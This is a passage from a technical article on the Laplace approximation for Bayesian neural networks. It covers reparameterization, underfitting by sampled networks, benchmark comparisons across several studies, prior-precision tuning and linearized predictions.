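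Dinh and colleagues discuss both changes of coordinates and moves between different weights, while Roy and colleagues focus on moves between weights. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, study changes of coordinates and use the word "symmetry" for moves between weights. They argue that a change of coordinates seems to alter the sharpness of a minimum only because people forget to convert the metric, the rule that gives the length of a small step.

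In the θ coordinates, most people use the ordinary squared Euclidean length, dθ₁² + dθ₂², so the metric is the identity matrix and is easy to leave out. In the new coordinates, the same squared length is 4dψ₁² + ¼dψ₂², so the metric M is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and ¼. Kristiadi and colleagues multiply the Hessian H by the inverse of the metric and prove that the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of M⁻¹H at a minimum are the same in all coordinates. Here, M⁻¹H has rows (25, 25) and (400, 400) in the new coordinates, and its largest eigenvalue is 425, the same as in the original coordinates.

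The proof does not make the networks at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) equally sharp. If the metric M is Euclidean length in θ, the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹H is 200 at the first and 425 at the second, in any coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues leave invariance under symmetry to future work. Removing the difference requires a metric that varies from point to point. If M measures each step relative to the size of the weight, its diagonal entries are 1/θ₁² and 1/θ₂², and the largest eigenvalue is 200 everywhere on the curve.

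If the metric and the prior are converted correctly, the Laplace Gaussian is preserved under a linear change of coordinates, such as the one from θ to ψ. A nonlinear change doesn't preserve it, because it bends the Gaussian's straight axes. Roy and colleagues credit MacKay with noting in 1998 that the choice of basis matters for Laplace approximations. In the two-weight network, if both weights are positive, using their logarithms as coordinates turns the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 into the straight line log θ₁ + log θ₂ = 0, and the Gaussian can lie along it.

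For the original loss with n = 100, the Laplace approximation in log θ₁ and log θ₂ gives slopes of 1.01 ± 0.10, which matches the spread of the exact posterior. The calculation includes the factor θ₁θ₂ that the change of coordinates introduces into the posterior density. The loss rises by 1.2 on average under this approximation, compared with 0.9 under the exact posterior and 10.3 under the usual Gaussian with the exact Hessian.

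Logarithms work here because the only family is a rescaling. In the three-weight network, they straighten the rescaling curve but not the second family, which trades slope against offset and along which θ₃ changes sign. The second family depends on the training inputs, so any coordinates that straighten it must depend on them too.

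## Where the probability lands: measurements of sampled networks

Researchers estimate how much of the Gaussian's probability lies on badly fitting weights in a real network by sampling weights from the Gaussian and scoring the network's predictions. A low score is evidence against the Gaussian only if samples from the true posterior would score higher. Those samples also fit the training data worse than θ* does, so it helps to know how much worse to expect.

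### How much extra loss is normal

If the loss is exactly quadratic, the Laplace approximation is exact. Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a sample then lies z/√λ from the trained weights θ*, where z is a standard normal draw. This raises the loss by ½λ(z/√λ)² = ½z², which averages ½ for any λ. A network with K weights has K such directions, so the total increase averages K/2, with a standard deviation of √(K/2). For 44,000 weights, the mean is 22,000 and the standard deviation is about 148, so almost every sample from the correct posterior has a much higher loss than the trained network.

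In the two-weight network, the quadratic model predicts that samples raise the loss by 1 on average. The average rise is 0.9 under the exact posterior but 10.3 under the Gaussian fitted with the exact Hessian. About 37% of that Gaussian's samples raise the loss by more than 3, compared with 5% predicted by the quadratic model and 4% under the exact posterior.

Only part of the K/2 comes from a worse fit to the data. In the GGN version, a direction in which the data contribute eigenvalue λ adds, on average, ½λ/(λ + α) to the data term and ½α/(λ + α) to the penalty on large weights. MacKay called the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions the number of well-determined parameters and wrote it γ. The data term should therefore rise by γ/2 on average, which is at most K/2 because γ cannot exceed K.

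Dividing by the number of training examples turns this into a limit on the average loss per example, the unit most papers report. For 44,000 weights and 60,000 training images, the limit is 0.37. Guessing gives a loss of 2.30, so if sampled networks of this size do no better, the Gaussian cannot be close to correct. For a network with 270,000 weights trained on 50,000 images, the limit is 2.7, which is too high to exclude even guessing. The true γ is probably much smaller for this network, because most eigenvalues are close to zero.

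A long Monte Carlo run would replace this estimate with a direct comparison. For this reason, *Walking on the Fiber* includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, among its baselines. Such comparisons are rare because they take a lot of computation. Murfet and colleagues made one on small networks, but the larger benchmarks compare the Gaussian's samples with the trained network.

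### A classifier that is steep on one side

A Gaussian can reach bad weights even without a bent valley. In the lopsided logistic regression of Bergamin and colleagues, described earlier, only the prior stops the weights from growing in the right direction, while the loss soon rises steeply in the opposite one. The Hessian at θ* reflects the gentle curvature there, so the Gaussian is wide enough to put samples on the steep side.

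A version with a single weight gives numbers that are easy to check. Take five points at x = 1 from class A and five at x = −1 from class B. Let the probability of class A be 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) and set α = 0.01. The loss is

L(θ) = 10 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.005θ²

The negative log posterior has its minimum at θ = 5.2, where its second derivative is 0.062, so the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centered there with a standard deviation of 4.0. Nearly 10% of samples from this Gaussian have a negative θ and misclassify all ten points. Under the exact posterior, the probability of a negative θ is about 1 in 50,000.

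Averaging the predictions hides most of this. At x = 1, the average probability of the correct class is about 88% under the Gaussian and 99% under the exact posterior. Both pick the right class, but the Gaussian is much less confident than it should be. Bergamin and colleagues likewise found that the standard Laplace approximation's averaged predictions still solved their classification problem easily but represented the uncertainty less accurately.

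### Early reports and small regression networks

Researchers noticed the problem long before they could explain it. According to Bergamin and colleagues, Neil Lawrence described it in his 2001 PhD thesis, and Ritter and colleagues described it again in 2018, in the work that revived the Laplace approximation for neural networks. Both found that sampled networks did poorly in regression even with a well-behaved Hessian and a tuned prior precision.

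Bergamin and colleagues repeated the test on a standard one-dimensional regression dataset of 200 points, 150 of them for training. They used one network with a single hidden layer of 15 neurons and another with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each. For both networks, the functions sampled from the Gaussian deviated from the data.

Roy and colleagues state that this kind of underfitting appears only in overparameterized models, but the weight counts do not fully support this claim. Based on their layer sizes, the two regression networks have 46 and 141 weights, fewer than the 150 training points. A more likely explanation is that many eigenvalues are far below α, even though few or none are exactly zero.

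### Three benchmark studies

Three studies measured the standard Laplace approximation over all of a network's weights on classification tasks, each as a baseline for a new method.

Bergamin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons on the banana dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They also trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 images from MNIST and another on 5,000 from Fashion-MNIST. For the banana data they averaged the predictions of 100 sampled networks, and for the images 25. They repeated each experiment over three to five training runs and chose α by maximizing the evidence.

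Roy and colleagues trained a 44,000-weight LeNet, an early convolutional design, on each of the same two image datasets, and a 272,378-weight ResNet on CIFAR-10. They built the covariance with the Lanczos algorithm, used 20 samples, and picked α from a grid of values.

Jacobsen and colleagues also used a LeNet with about 44,000 weights, but computed its curvature matrix from 1,000 randomly chosen training images and kept a low-rank version. For the banana data, they trained a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons on 265 points. They chose α using the evidence and drew 100 samples for the images and 50 for the banana data.

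The table gives test results for the trained network and for the standard Laplace approximation around it.

| Study | Data | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, sampled | NLL, trained | NLL, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergamin and colleagues | Banana | 86.7% | 59.5% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | MNIST | 95.0% | 88.7% | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 79.9% | 74.9% | 0.54 | 1.03 |
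| Roy and colleagues | MNIST | 98.8% | 14.6% | 0.04 | 3.81 |
| Roy and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 9.8% | 0.28 | 4.51 |
| Roy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.7% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Banana | 88.4% | 49.4% | 0.28 | 941 |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | MNIST | 99.1% | 56.4% | 0.10 | 11.5 |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 88.8% | 14.7% | 0.48 | 53.5 |

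The Gaussian's samples do worse than the trained network in every row. For the two LeNets the rise in loss is at least ten times the limit of 0.37 per image. (The limit applies to training images, but the expected rise on similar test images is about the same.)

The mildest results also exceed their limit. Bergamin and colleagues' convolutional network has roughly 1,800 weights, based on its layer sizes and assuming its convolutions use no padding. Half of that, divided by 5,000 training images, gives a limit of 0.18. The measured rise in loss is 0.70 on MNIST and 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST. The individual networks are probably worse than these figures suggest, because the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the networks behind it.

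The limit is inconclusive for CIFAR-10, where the loss rose by only 0.66. Losing almost 20 points of accuracy is a poor result for a method meant to improve predictions, but without a Monte Carlo reference it's hard to say how much of that drop would also occur under the true posterior.

### What the scores measure

Some of the differences between the studies' results come from the scoring. Jacobsen and colleagues scored each sampled network separately on the banana data and averaged the scores, while Bergamin and colleagues scored the averaged prediction. The first method shows more directly where the probability lands, but it produces enormous losses, because one network that gives a correct answer a probability of e^(−1000) contributes 1,000 to the NLL. On the banana data, the average loss was 941 with a standard error of 614, so a few very poor networks probably account for most of it.

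Jacobsen and colleagues also appear to have scored networks separately in their image experiments, rather than scoring the averaged prediction. On Fashion-MNIST the accuracy was 14.7% and the ECE 0.825, which together imply an average confidence of about 97%. Averaging the predictions of networks that disagree could hardly produce such high confidence.

Bergamin and colleagues' predictions are instead underconfident. On MNIST, the ECE rose from 1.05% for the trained network to 42.1% for the sampled ones. Overconfidence can explain at most 11.3 points of that, because only 11.3% of the answers were wrong. The rest must come from averaged probabilities that were too low, as in the logistic regression. Each sampled network may give its answer a high probability, but the networks make different mistakes, so their average gives a lower probability even when it picks the right digit.

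The ECE of Roy and colleagues is not comparable with either. Their trained MNIST network had 98.8% accuracy and 99.2% average confidence, so its usual weighted ECE cannot exceed 0.02, but they report 0.198.

NLL can mislead in the other direction. Bergamin and colleagues also ran tests on six small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning problems, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons and a tuned α. The last column below gives the NLL of a classifier that assigns every class the same probability.

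| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, sampled | NLL, trained | NLL, sampled | NLL, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4 | 79.5% | 49.6% | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Glass | 6 | 63.8% | 26.3% | 2.08 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| Ionosphere | 2 | 86.0% | 58.1% | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Waveform | 3 | 82.3% | 64.3% | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Australian | 2 | 82.3% | 56.9% | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
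| Breast cancer | 2 | 96.1% | 72.0% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

On four of the six datasets, the standard Laplace approximation has a lower NLL than the trained network, although its accuracy is 18 to 38 points lower. After 10,000 passes through small datasets, the trained networks were so overconfident that near-uniform predictions had a lower NLL. On the ionosphere and Australian datasets, the sampled networks' NLL is almost exactly what they would get by giving each of the two classes a probability of one half. NLL alone could therefore make the approximation look like an improvement.

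Jacobsen and colleagues tested deeper networks on the same six datasets and scored each sampled network individually. Accuracy was close to chance on most datasets, for example 26.0% on the vehicle data and 16.5% on the glass data.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Poor accuracy in the sampled networks might be acceptable if they disagreed most on unfamiliar inputs, since a user could take predictions from the trained network and uncertainty from the samples. The studies tested for this disagreement by showing the networks images of a kind absent from the training data and computing the AUROC of the uncertainty score.

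Bergamin and colleagues tested their MNIST network on unfamiliar images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). The trained network alone had AUROCs of 0.78, 0.85 and 0.88, respectively. The standard Laplace approximation had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.77 and 0.81 with a tuned α, and was within 0.03 of chance on all three datasets without tuning.

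Roy and colleagues also found values near 0.5, the chance level, for the sampled LeNets on both datasets. Their sampled ResNet did better, with 0.69 for images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of different objects, and 0.60 for photographs of house numbers. The trained network, however, reached 0.87 and 0.88.

In Jacobsen and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment, the sampled networks had AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.44, so they tended to be more certain about digits and letters than about clothes. The trained network's AUROCs on the same test were 0.68 to 0.77. In these experiments, the disagreement between samples mostly reflects how badly each one fits, which varies little between familiar and unfamiliar images.

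### Why the results differ so much

On MNIST the three studies report accuracies of 88.7%, 14.6% and 56.4% for nominally the same method. The 56.4% is unrepresentative. When Jacobsen and colleagues repeated their experiment with two more trained networks, the sampled accuracies were 12.9% and 13.6%, although all three trained networks themselves scored about 99%. The published error bar of 0.9 points covers only different draws from one Gaussian, so it does not reflect the 43-point gap between training runs. On Fashion-MNIST the three runs gave 14.7%, 11.4% and 11.3%. For a LeNet with 44,000 weights, the two studies therefore agree fairly well, with most results only slightly better than chance.

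The choice of curvature matrix has an equally large effect. For the first of their MNIST networks, Jacobsen and colleagues compared three versions:

| Curvature matrix | Accuracy, sampled | NLL, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 10.1% | 240,053 |
| Kronecker-factored | 9.9% | 155,383 |
| Low-rank | 56.4% | 11.5 |

This ranking does not hold in other settings. For a LeNet of the same size on the same dataset, Roy and colleagues' diagonal version had an accuracy of 97.6% and an NLL of 0.078, while their closer approximation to the full GGN had an accuracy of only 14.6%.

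Much of this reversal comes from the variance that each matrix gives the flat directions. The Lanczos version gives at least 42,000 of the 44,000 directions a variance of 1/α. Even at α = 100, the highest value in Roy and colleagues' grid, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to each weight. The largest layer of a LeNet of this size has 256 inputs per neuron, and standard initialization schemes give its weights a typical size of 0.04 to 0.06. The noise is probably as large as many of the weights, even after training. A diagonal matrix gives each weight a variance of 1/(Gᵢᵢ + α), which can be much smaller than 1/α because Gᵢᵢ is a sum over 60,000 images.

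The amount of data used to compute the matrix matters for the same reason. The loss is a sum over the whole training set, so a Hessian computed from 1,000 of 60,000 images is about 60 times too small unless the program scales it up. Without scaling, the Gaussian would be up to √60, or about 7.7, times too wide in the steep directions. Scaling roughly corrects this, but the matrix still has no information about directions that only the other 59,000 images constrain. The two diagonal results differ in both the data used and how α was chosen, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

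Bergamin and colleagues probably benefited from using a small convolutional network, about 25 times smaller than a LeNet. But the small size wasn't enough by itself, because with an untuned α the same network had an accuracy of 8.1% on MNIST, slightly below chance.

### Choosing the prior precision

Raising α after training is the usual remedy, and in the study by Bergamin and colleagues it made a large difference:

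| Data | Trained network | Sampled, α untuned | Sampled, α tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 86.7% | 48.9% | 59.5% |
| MNIST | 95.0% | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.9% | 10.2% | 74.9% |
| Vehicle | 79.5% | 23.9% | 49.6% |

They chose α by maximizing the evidence. If the trained weights stay fixed, the GGN version of the Laplace formula gives, up to terms that do not depend on α,

log evidence ≈ −½α‖θ*‖² + ½K log α − ½ Σᵢ log(λᵢ + α)

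where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the GGN. The first two terms measure how well a prior of that width suits the trained weights, and the last is the log volume of the Gaussian. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives MacKay's rule:

α = γ / ‖θ*‖²

The best α is γ, the number of well-determined parameters, divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Since γ depends on α, a program repeats the calculation until α stops changing. The method needs no held-out data or sampled networks.

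The second advantage is also a weakness, because the formula does not depend on how well the samples fit. In the two-weight network γ is almost exactly 1 and ‖θ*‖² is 2, so the rule gives α = 0.5. This is a good estimate of the prior, since exact integration puts the best value near 0.6. But it is lower than the α = 1 used in training, so it widens the Gaussian along the valley, and the average rise in the original loss grows from 38.9 to 152. Matching the exact posterior's average rise of 0.9 would take an α of about 10. The tuning helped Bergamin and colleagues' networks because the rule happened to give them a larger α than the default, but the rule does not guarantee that this value is large enough.

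The alternative is to try several values of α, test the sampled networks on held-out data and keep the value with the best score. Roy and colleagues did this with values of 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. This method penalizes bad samples, but it requires a full round of predictions for each value. The chosen α also reflects how wide the Gaussian can be before it fails, which has little to do with prior beliefs about the weights.

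α acts almost entirely on the flat directions. Raising it from 1 to 100 in the two-weight network cuts the variance along the valley a hundredfold, but the variance across it by only a third. Narrowing the Gaussian along the valley is harmless there because all the weights on the valley floor compute the same function. But in a network with data-dependent reparameterizations, the flat directions also contain the uncertainty about new inputs.

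The three-weight network from the previous section, θ₁θ₂x + θ₃ with one observation at x = 1, has both kinds of direction. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the outputs of networks sampled from the GGN version centered on (1, 1, 1).

| Distribution | Output at x = 1 (data) | Output at x = −1 (no data) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 1.7 |
| Laplace, α = 1 | 1.7 ± 0.75 | 0.3 ± 1.8 |
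| Laplace, α = 10 | 2.0 ± 0.12 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Laplace, α = 100 | 2.0 ± 0.09 | 0.0 ± 0.17 |

With α = 1, the uncertainty at x = −1 is about right, but the samples miss the observation at x = 1 by several times the noise level of 0.1. With α = 100, they fit the observation, but the uncertainty at x = −1 is a tenth of what it should be, so the predictions are almost as certain at x = −1, where there is no data, as at x = 1. No single α gives accurate predictions at both points, because the exact posterior spreads widely along a curved surface and the Gaussian can spread widely only along straight lines.

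Roy and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. They needed a large α to get meaningful samples at all. They say this is why accuracy fell only to 71.7%, and they note that such large values shrink the predictive uncertainty almost to zero. They left the diagonal version out of the CIFAR-10 comparison because it often became nearly deterministic when α was high enough to prevent severe underfitting.

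### Where the standard approximation does no harm

The approximation works much better when most of the network's weights are held fixed. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, a Laplace approximation over the last layer stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the trained network's accuracy. For CIFAR-10, where the last layer was too large for a full matrix, they used only the last 1,000 weights.

| Data | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, last layer | NLL, trained | NLL, last layer |
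|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 90.1% | 0.279 | 0.280 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 89.9% | 0.333 | 0.343 |

The class scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so no uncertain weights are multiplied together, and there are no rescaling curves that a straight step would leave. The cross-entropy loss is still lopsided, as in logistic regression, but it is convex. A linear layer does not guarantee good results, however, as Murfet and colleagues got poor ones with the last layer.

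The last-layer version also added very little. Its AUROC for telling clothing from MNIST digits was 0.904, against 0.907 for the trained network alone, and the two differed by at most 0.01 in the other seven comparisons. The well-tuned diagonal version, which covers all the weights, lost 1.2 points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. It raised the AUROC slightly in one of six comparisons and lowered it by up to 0.04 in the other five.

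## Predicting with a linearized network

A large α keeps sampled networks close to the trained one, but it also removes most of the uncertainty about new inputs. Another remedy leaves the Gaussian as it is and changes the function that the samples go into. The program still draws weights θ from the Gaussian around θ*, but instead of running the network on them it evaluates the network's first-order expansion:

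f_lin(θ, x) = f(θ*, x) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

Here J(x) is the Jacobian for input x, computed once at the trained weights. The expansion is linear in the weights, but it can be as complicated a function of x as the network itself.

Bergamin and colleagues trace this linearized Laplace approximation to MacKay (1992). *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019) derived it for regression by relating networks to Gaussian processes. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared it with newer methods, also on regression. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) extended it to classification.

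In the two-weight network, J(x) at (1, 1) is (x, x), so the linearized function is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)x. The sample (2, 0) lies on the Gaussian's long axis. With these weights, the real network outputs zero for every input, while the linearized function has slope 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the same as the trained network. Under the GGN Gaussian with n = 100, the slope is 1.00 ± 0.10 for the linearized function and 0.50 ± 0.71 for the real network. The slope's standard deviation under the exact posterior is 0.10.

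### Predictions without sampling

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so in regression the average over weights has a formula and needs no samples:

p(y | x, D) ≈ N(f(θ*, x), σ² + J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ)

The mean is the trained network's own output, so linearization can't improve or damage the point prediction. It only adds an error bar.

A two-class network has one output a, and its probability for the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−a)). If the linearized output has variance s², MacKay's approximation to the average probability replaces a with a/√(1 + πs²/8). An output of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and averaging with s = 3 lowers it to 80%. Averaging never moves the probability across 50%, because the Gaussian is symmetric around the trained network's output. With exact averaging, a two-class linearized classifier therefore has the same accuracy as the trained network, and any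 difference in a published table comes from finite sampling. With three or more classes, the averaged prediction can choose a different class from the trained network.

A linearized network's accuracy comes mostly from θ*, so a high score is limited evidence that the approximate posterior is good. Accuracy is a stronger test for a sampled network, because it depends on the weights drawn from that posterior.

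### The Gaussian describes a linear model

Foong and colleagues called the improvement from linearization "surprising given linearisation adds another approximation", and in 2024 Roy and colleagues still described the reason as an open problem.

Immer and colleagues argue that, for consistency, predictions should use the linearized network. The GGN is the exact Hessian of the linearized model, so a Laplace approximation that uses the GGN has already replaced the original network with that model.

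Khan and colleagues prove a stronger statement. The GGN Gaussian is the exact posterior of a linear regression on the features J(x), with the same prior and with adjusted targets

ỹₙ = J(xₙ)θ* − Λₙ⁻¹rₙ

where rₙ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and Λₙ is the second derivative. In the two-weight network with 100 observations and noise variance 1, J(xₙ)θ* is 2xₙ and Λₙ⁻¹rₙ is xₙ − yₙ, so the adjusted target is xₙ + yₙ. The regression fits (θ₁ + θ₂)x to these targets. By symmetry the two weights have the same posterior mean m, and it solves 101m + 100m = 100 × (1 + 1.01). That gives m = 1, the trained weights. The precision matrix has rows (101, 100) and (100, 101), the same as the GGN plus prior.

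In this regression the Gaussian's variance of 1 along (1, −1) is correct, and no prediction depends on it.

Immer and colleagues also give an example in which the posterior is lopsided rather than bent. The data are points on a line, with class 0 to the left of zero and class 1 to the right, and the network is 5 tanh(wx + b). The weight w was positive in all 100,000 samples they drew from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and extends to negative w, where the network assigns every point to the wrong class.

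Suppose the trained values are w = 3 and b = 0. At x = 1 the output is 4.98. A draw of w = −3 changes the output to −4.98, a confident mistake. The linearized output for the same draw is 4.98 + 0.049 × (−6) = 4.68, because the tanh is nearly flat there and the output's derivative with respect to w is only 0.049.

### Steps that change no training output

Roy and colleagues attribute the improvement to invariance. Moving the weights any distance within the kernel does not change a linear model's training outputs, so linearization removes the cause of the misfit without shrinking the Gaussian.

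Linearization helps with the three-weight network θ₁θ₂x + θ₃, trained on one observation at x = 1. Without linearization, no single α made the sampled networks accurate both at the observation and away from it. With linearization and α = 1, the outputs are 2.0 ± 0.1 at x = 1 and 0.0 ± 1.6 at x = −1, close to the exact posterior's 2.0 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 1.7. The kernel steps that ruined the fit at x = 1 no longer change the output there, but they still produce about the right spread at x = −1.

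Consistency identifies the model that has the Gaussian as its posterior, and invariance explains why such a wide Gaussian does not ruin that model's predictions. Two variations on the examples show that neither explanation is sufficient alone.

In the first case, a program uses the exact Hessian at (1, 1) instead of the GGN. The Gaussian no longer matches the linearized model, so the consistency argument doesn't apply. But the linearized slope still has a standard deviation of 0.10, because steps along (1, −1) don't change it, whichever matrix sets their length.

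In the second case, the network is already linear in its weights, as in the one-weight logistic regression described earlier, where nearly 10% of the Gaussian's samples misclassify all ten points. Linearizing it gives the same function, so consistency holds perfectly but the bad samples remain. Linearization corrects for outputs that depend nonlinearly on the weights, but not for a loss that is asymmetric in those outputs. It also makes no difference to a Laplace approximation over the last layer, because the outputs are already linear in that layer's weights.

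Neither explanation makes the Gaussian a better description of the network's posterior, and the sample (2, 0) is as bad a set of weights as before.

### Classification benchmarks

The table adds linearized results to the three benchmark studies from the previous section. It also includes results from Immer and colleagues, who used convolutional networks and a Kronecker-factored GGN and chose α separately for each method by its NLL on held-out data.

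| Study | Data | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, sampled | Accuracy, linearized | NLL, trained | NLL, linearized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergamin and colleagues | Banana | 86.7% | 59.5% | 87.0% | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | MNIST | 95.0% | 88.7% | 94.9% | 0.167 | 0.204 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 79.9% | 74.9% | 79.9% | 0.541 | 0.549 |
| Immer and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 91.4% | 84.4% | 92.3% | 0.258 | 0.244 |
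| Immer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 21.7% | 81.4% | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Roy and colleagues | MNIST | 98.8% | 14.6% | 92.6% | 0.042 | 0.306 |
| Roy and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% | 0.279 | 0.423 |
| Roy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% | 0.333 | 0.614 |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | MNIST | 99.1% | 56.4% | 86.0% | 0.10 | 2.61 |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 88.8% | 14.7% | 38.5% | 0.48 | 11.6 |

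With the same Gaussian over the weights, the linearized network predicts better than the real network in every row, usually by a wide margin. Its NLL is lower than that of the trained network alone in only three of the ten rows, and the gains are small. It does better against the trained network on small tabular datasets. Bergamin and colleagues found that linearization gave a lower NLL on five of six, though their trained networks were badly overconfident. Immer and colleagues had better-tuned networks, and linearization roughly matched them on seven of eight datasets. The exception was a set of handwritten digits, where the linearized NLL was 0.250 and the trained network's was 0.094.

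Linearized predictions are also less sensitive to α. On the banana data, Bergamin and colleagues' sampled networks had an accuracy of 48.9% with an untuned α, while the linearized networks had 86.9%. The linearized networks' NLL still rose from 0.325 to 0.403.

A linear model should hardly underfit, so the losses in the last five rows probably come from the curvature matrix. Parameter steps leave the linear model's predictions on the training data unchanged only if they lie in the kernel of the GGN for all of that data. Roy and colleagues' truncated Lanczos matrix also gives the prior's variance to directions that the data constrain.

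Suppose one of those directions has eigenvalue 50 and α is 1. Sampling along that direction raises the linear model's data loss by 0.49 on average if the Gaussian includes the eigenvalue, and by 25 if the Gaussian omits it. Linearization doesn't prevent this, because the linear model's training outputs change along that direction. This probably also explains why Fifen and colleagues' linearized predictions got worse when they used the prior's variance outside the best 1,000 directions.

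Jacobsen and colleagues went further and computed a low-rank matrix from 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, which probably explains much of the 38.5%. It can't be the only cause, because Immer and colleagues ran a version of the linear model that used only 3,200 training images and matched the trained network's 91.4% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. However, they chose α on held-out data, while Jacobsen and colleagues chose it by the evidence, a criterion that doesn't involve checking predictions.

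The results also depend on how predictions are scored. Jacobsen and colleagues scored each sampled function separately on the tabular datasets, and the linearized NLL was worse than guessing on all six (5.45 on the vehicle data, where guessing gives 1.39). Kernel steps leave the linear model's output unchanged only on the training inputs. On a test input they can change it a lot, so a single sampled function may predict badly there even though the average over many is sensible.

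### Gaps between the data

Foong and colleagues tested whether the error bars grow where data are missing. They fitted a network with 50 hidden neurons to two separate clusters of points on a sine curve. The linearized error bars were narrow at the clusters and wide between them, as were those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight an independent Gaussian, produced error bars about as narrow in the gap as at the data. The plot omits the sampled Laplace approximation because its error bars filled the figure.

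They then built a harder test from nine UCI regression datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the data by that variable and held out the middle third as the test set. The next table compares these gap tests with ordinary random splits for networks with one hidden layer. The scores are NLLs, which can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed one.

| Dataset | Test points | Trained | Sampled | Linearized |
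|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Random | 1.12 | 2.77 | 0.82 |
| Energy | Gap | 105 | 14.1 | 6.5 |
| Yacht | Random | 2.51 | 3.75 | 1.01 |
| Yacht | Gap | 2.63 | 3.95 | 1.33 |
| Naval | Random | −5.48 | −3.19 | −6.40 |
| Naval | Gap | 260 | −2.20 | 15.7 |

On the random splits, the linearized method beat the sampled one on all nine datasets and usually beat the trained network too. In the gap tests on energy and naval, the trained network had a very large loss because its fixed error bar was far too narrow for its mistakes. Linearization removed most of that loss.

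The naval gap is the exception, where the sampled networks did much better than the linearized ones. The sampled predictions are too wide nearly everywhere, and in this gap the extra width probably covered the trained network's error. With two hidden layers the order reversed (52.0 for sampled, 20.8 for linearized), so the result depends on the network.

Linearized networks gave mixed results at detecting unfamiliar images. Immer and colleagues' linearized Fashion-MNIST network separated clothes from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.864 for the trained network. For CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the linearized network scored 0.843 and the trained one 0.792. In Roy and colleagues' experiments the linearized network did worse than the trained one, for example scoring 0.758 against 0.907 at separating MNIST digits from clothes. Jacobsen and colleagues' linearized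 Fashion-MNIST network scored 0.43, which is below chance. The ranking of these results matches the quality of the fits in the earlier table, so the failures probably have the same cause as the poor fits.

Immer and colleagues also compared linearization with narrowing the Gaussian, using a damping method from Ritter and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the real network with damped samples had a slightly better NLL than the linearized one, 0.588 against 0.601, but its AUROC was only 0.783. That fits the three-weight example, in which a narrow Gaussian recovers the fit but loses the uncertainty away from the data. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods had nearly the same AUROC.

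### Limits of a single Jacobian

The prediction now averages over functions that are linear in the weights, and in general the network can't compute any of them, whatever its weights. In regression, these functions are spread symmetrically around the trained network's function. If the predictions of networks in the true posterior lie mostly on one side of the trained network's prediction, or fall into two distinct groups, the linearized error bar can't show it.

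The width of the linearized network's predictive distribution depends entirely on derivatives at one point, which can be unrepresentative. Suppose the data for the two-weight network average 0, so that training ends at (0, 0). Both derivatives of θ₁θ₂x are zero there, so the linearized slope is 0 with no uncertainty, for every input and every α. With 100 observations, the exact posterior gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.08. Sampling weights from the Laplace approximation and using them in the original network overestimates the uncertainty, giving a standard deviation of 1.

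In a ReLU network, J(x) also jumps where a change in x switches a neuron on or off. Foong and colleagues found that the linearized error bars of ReLU networks were discontinuous, and used tanh networks instead.

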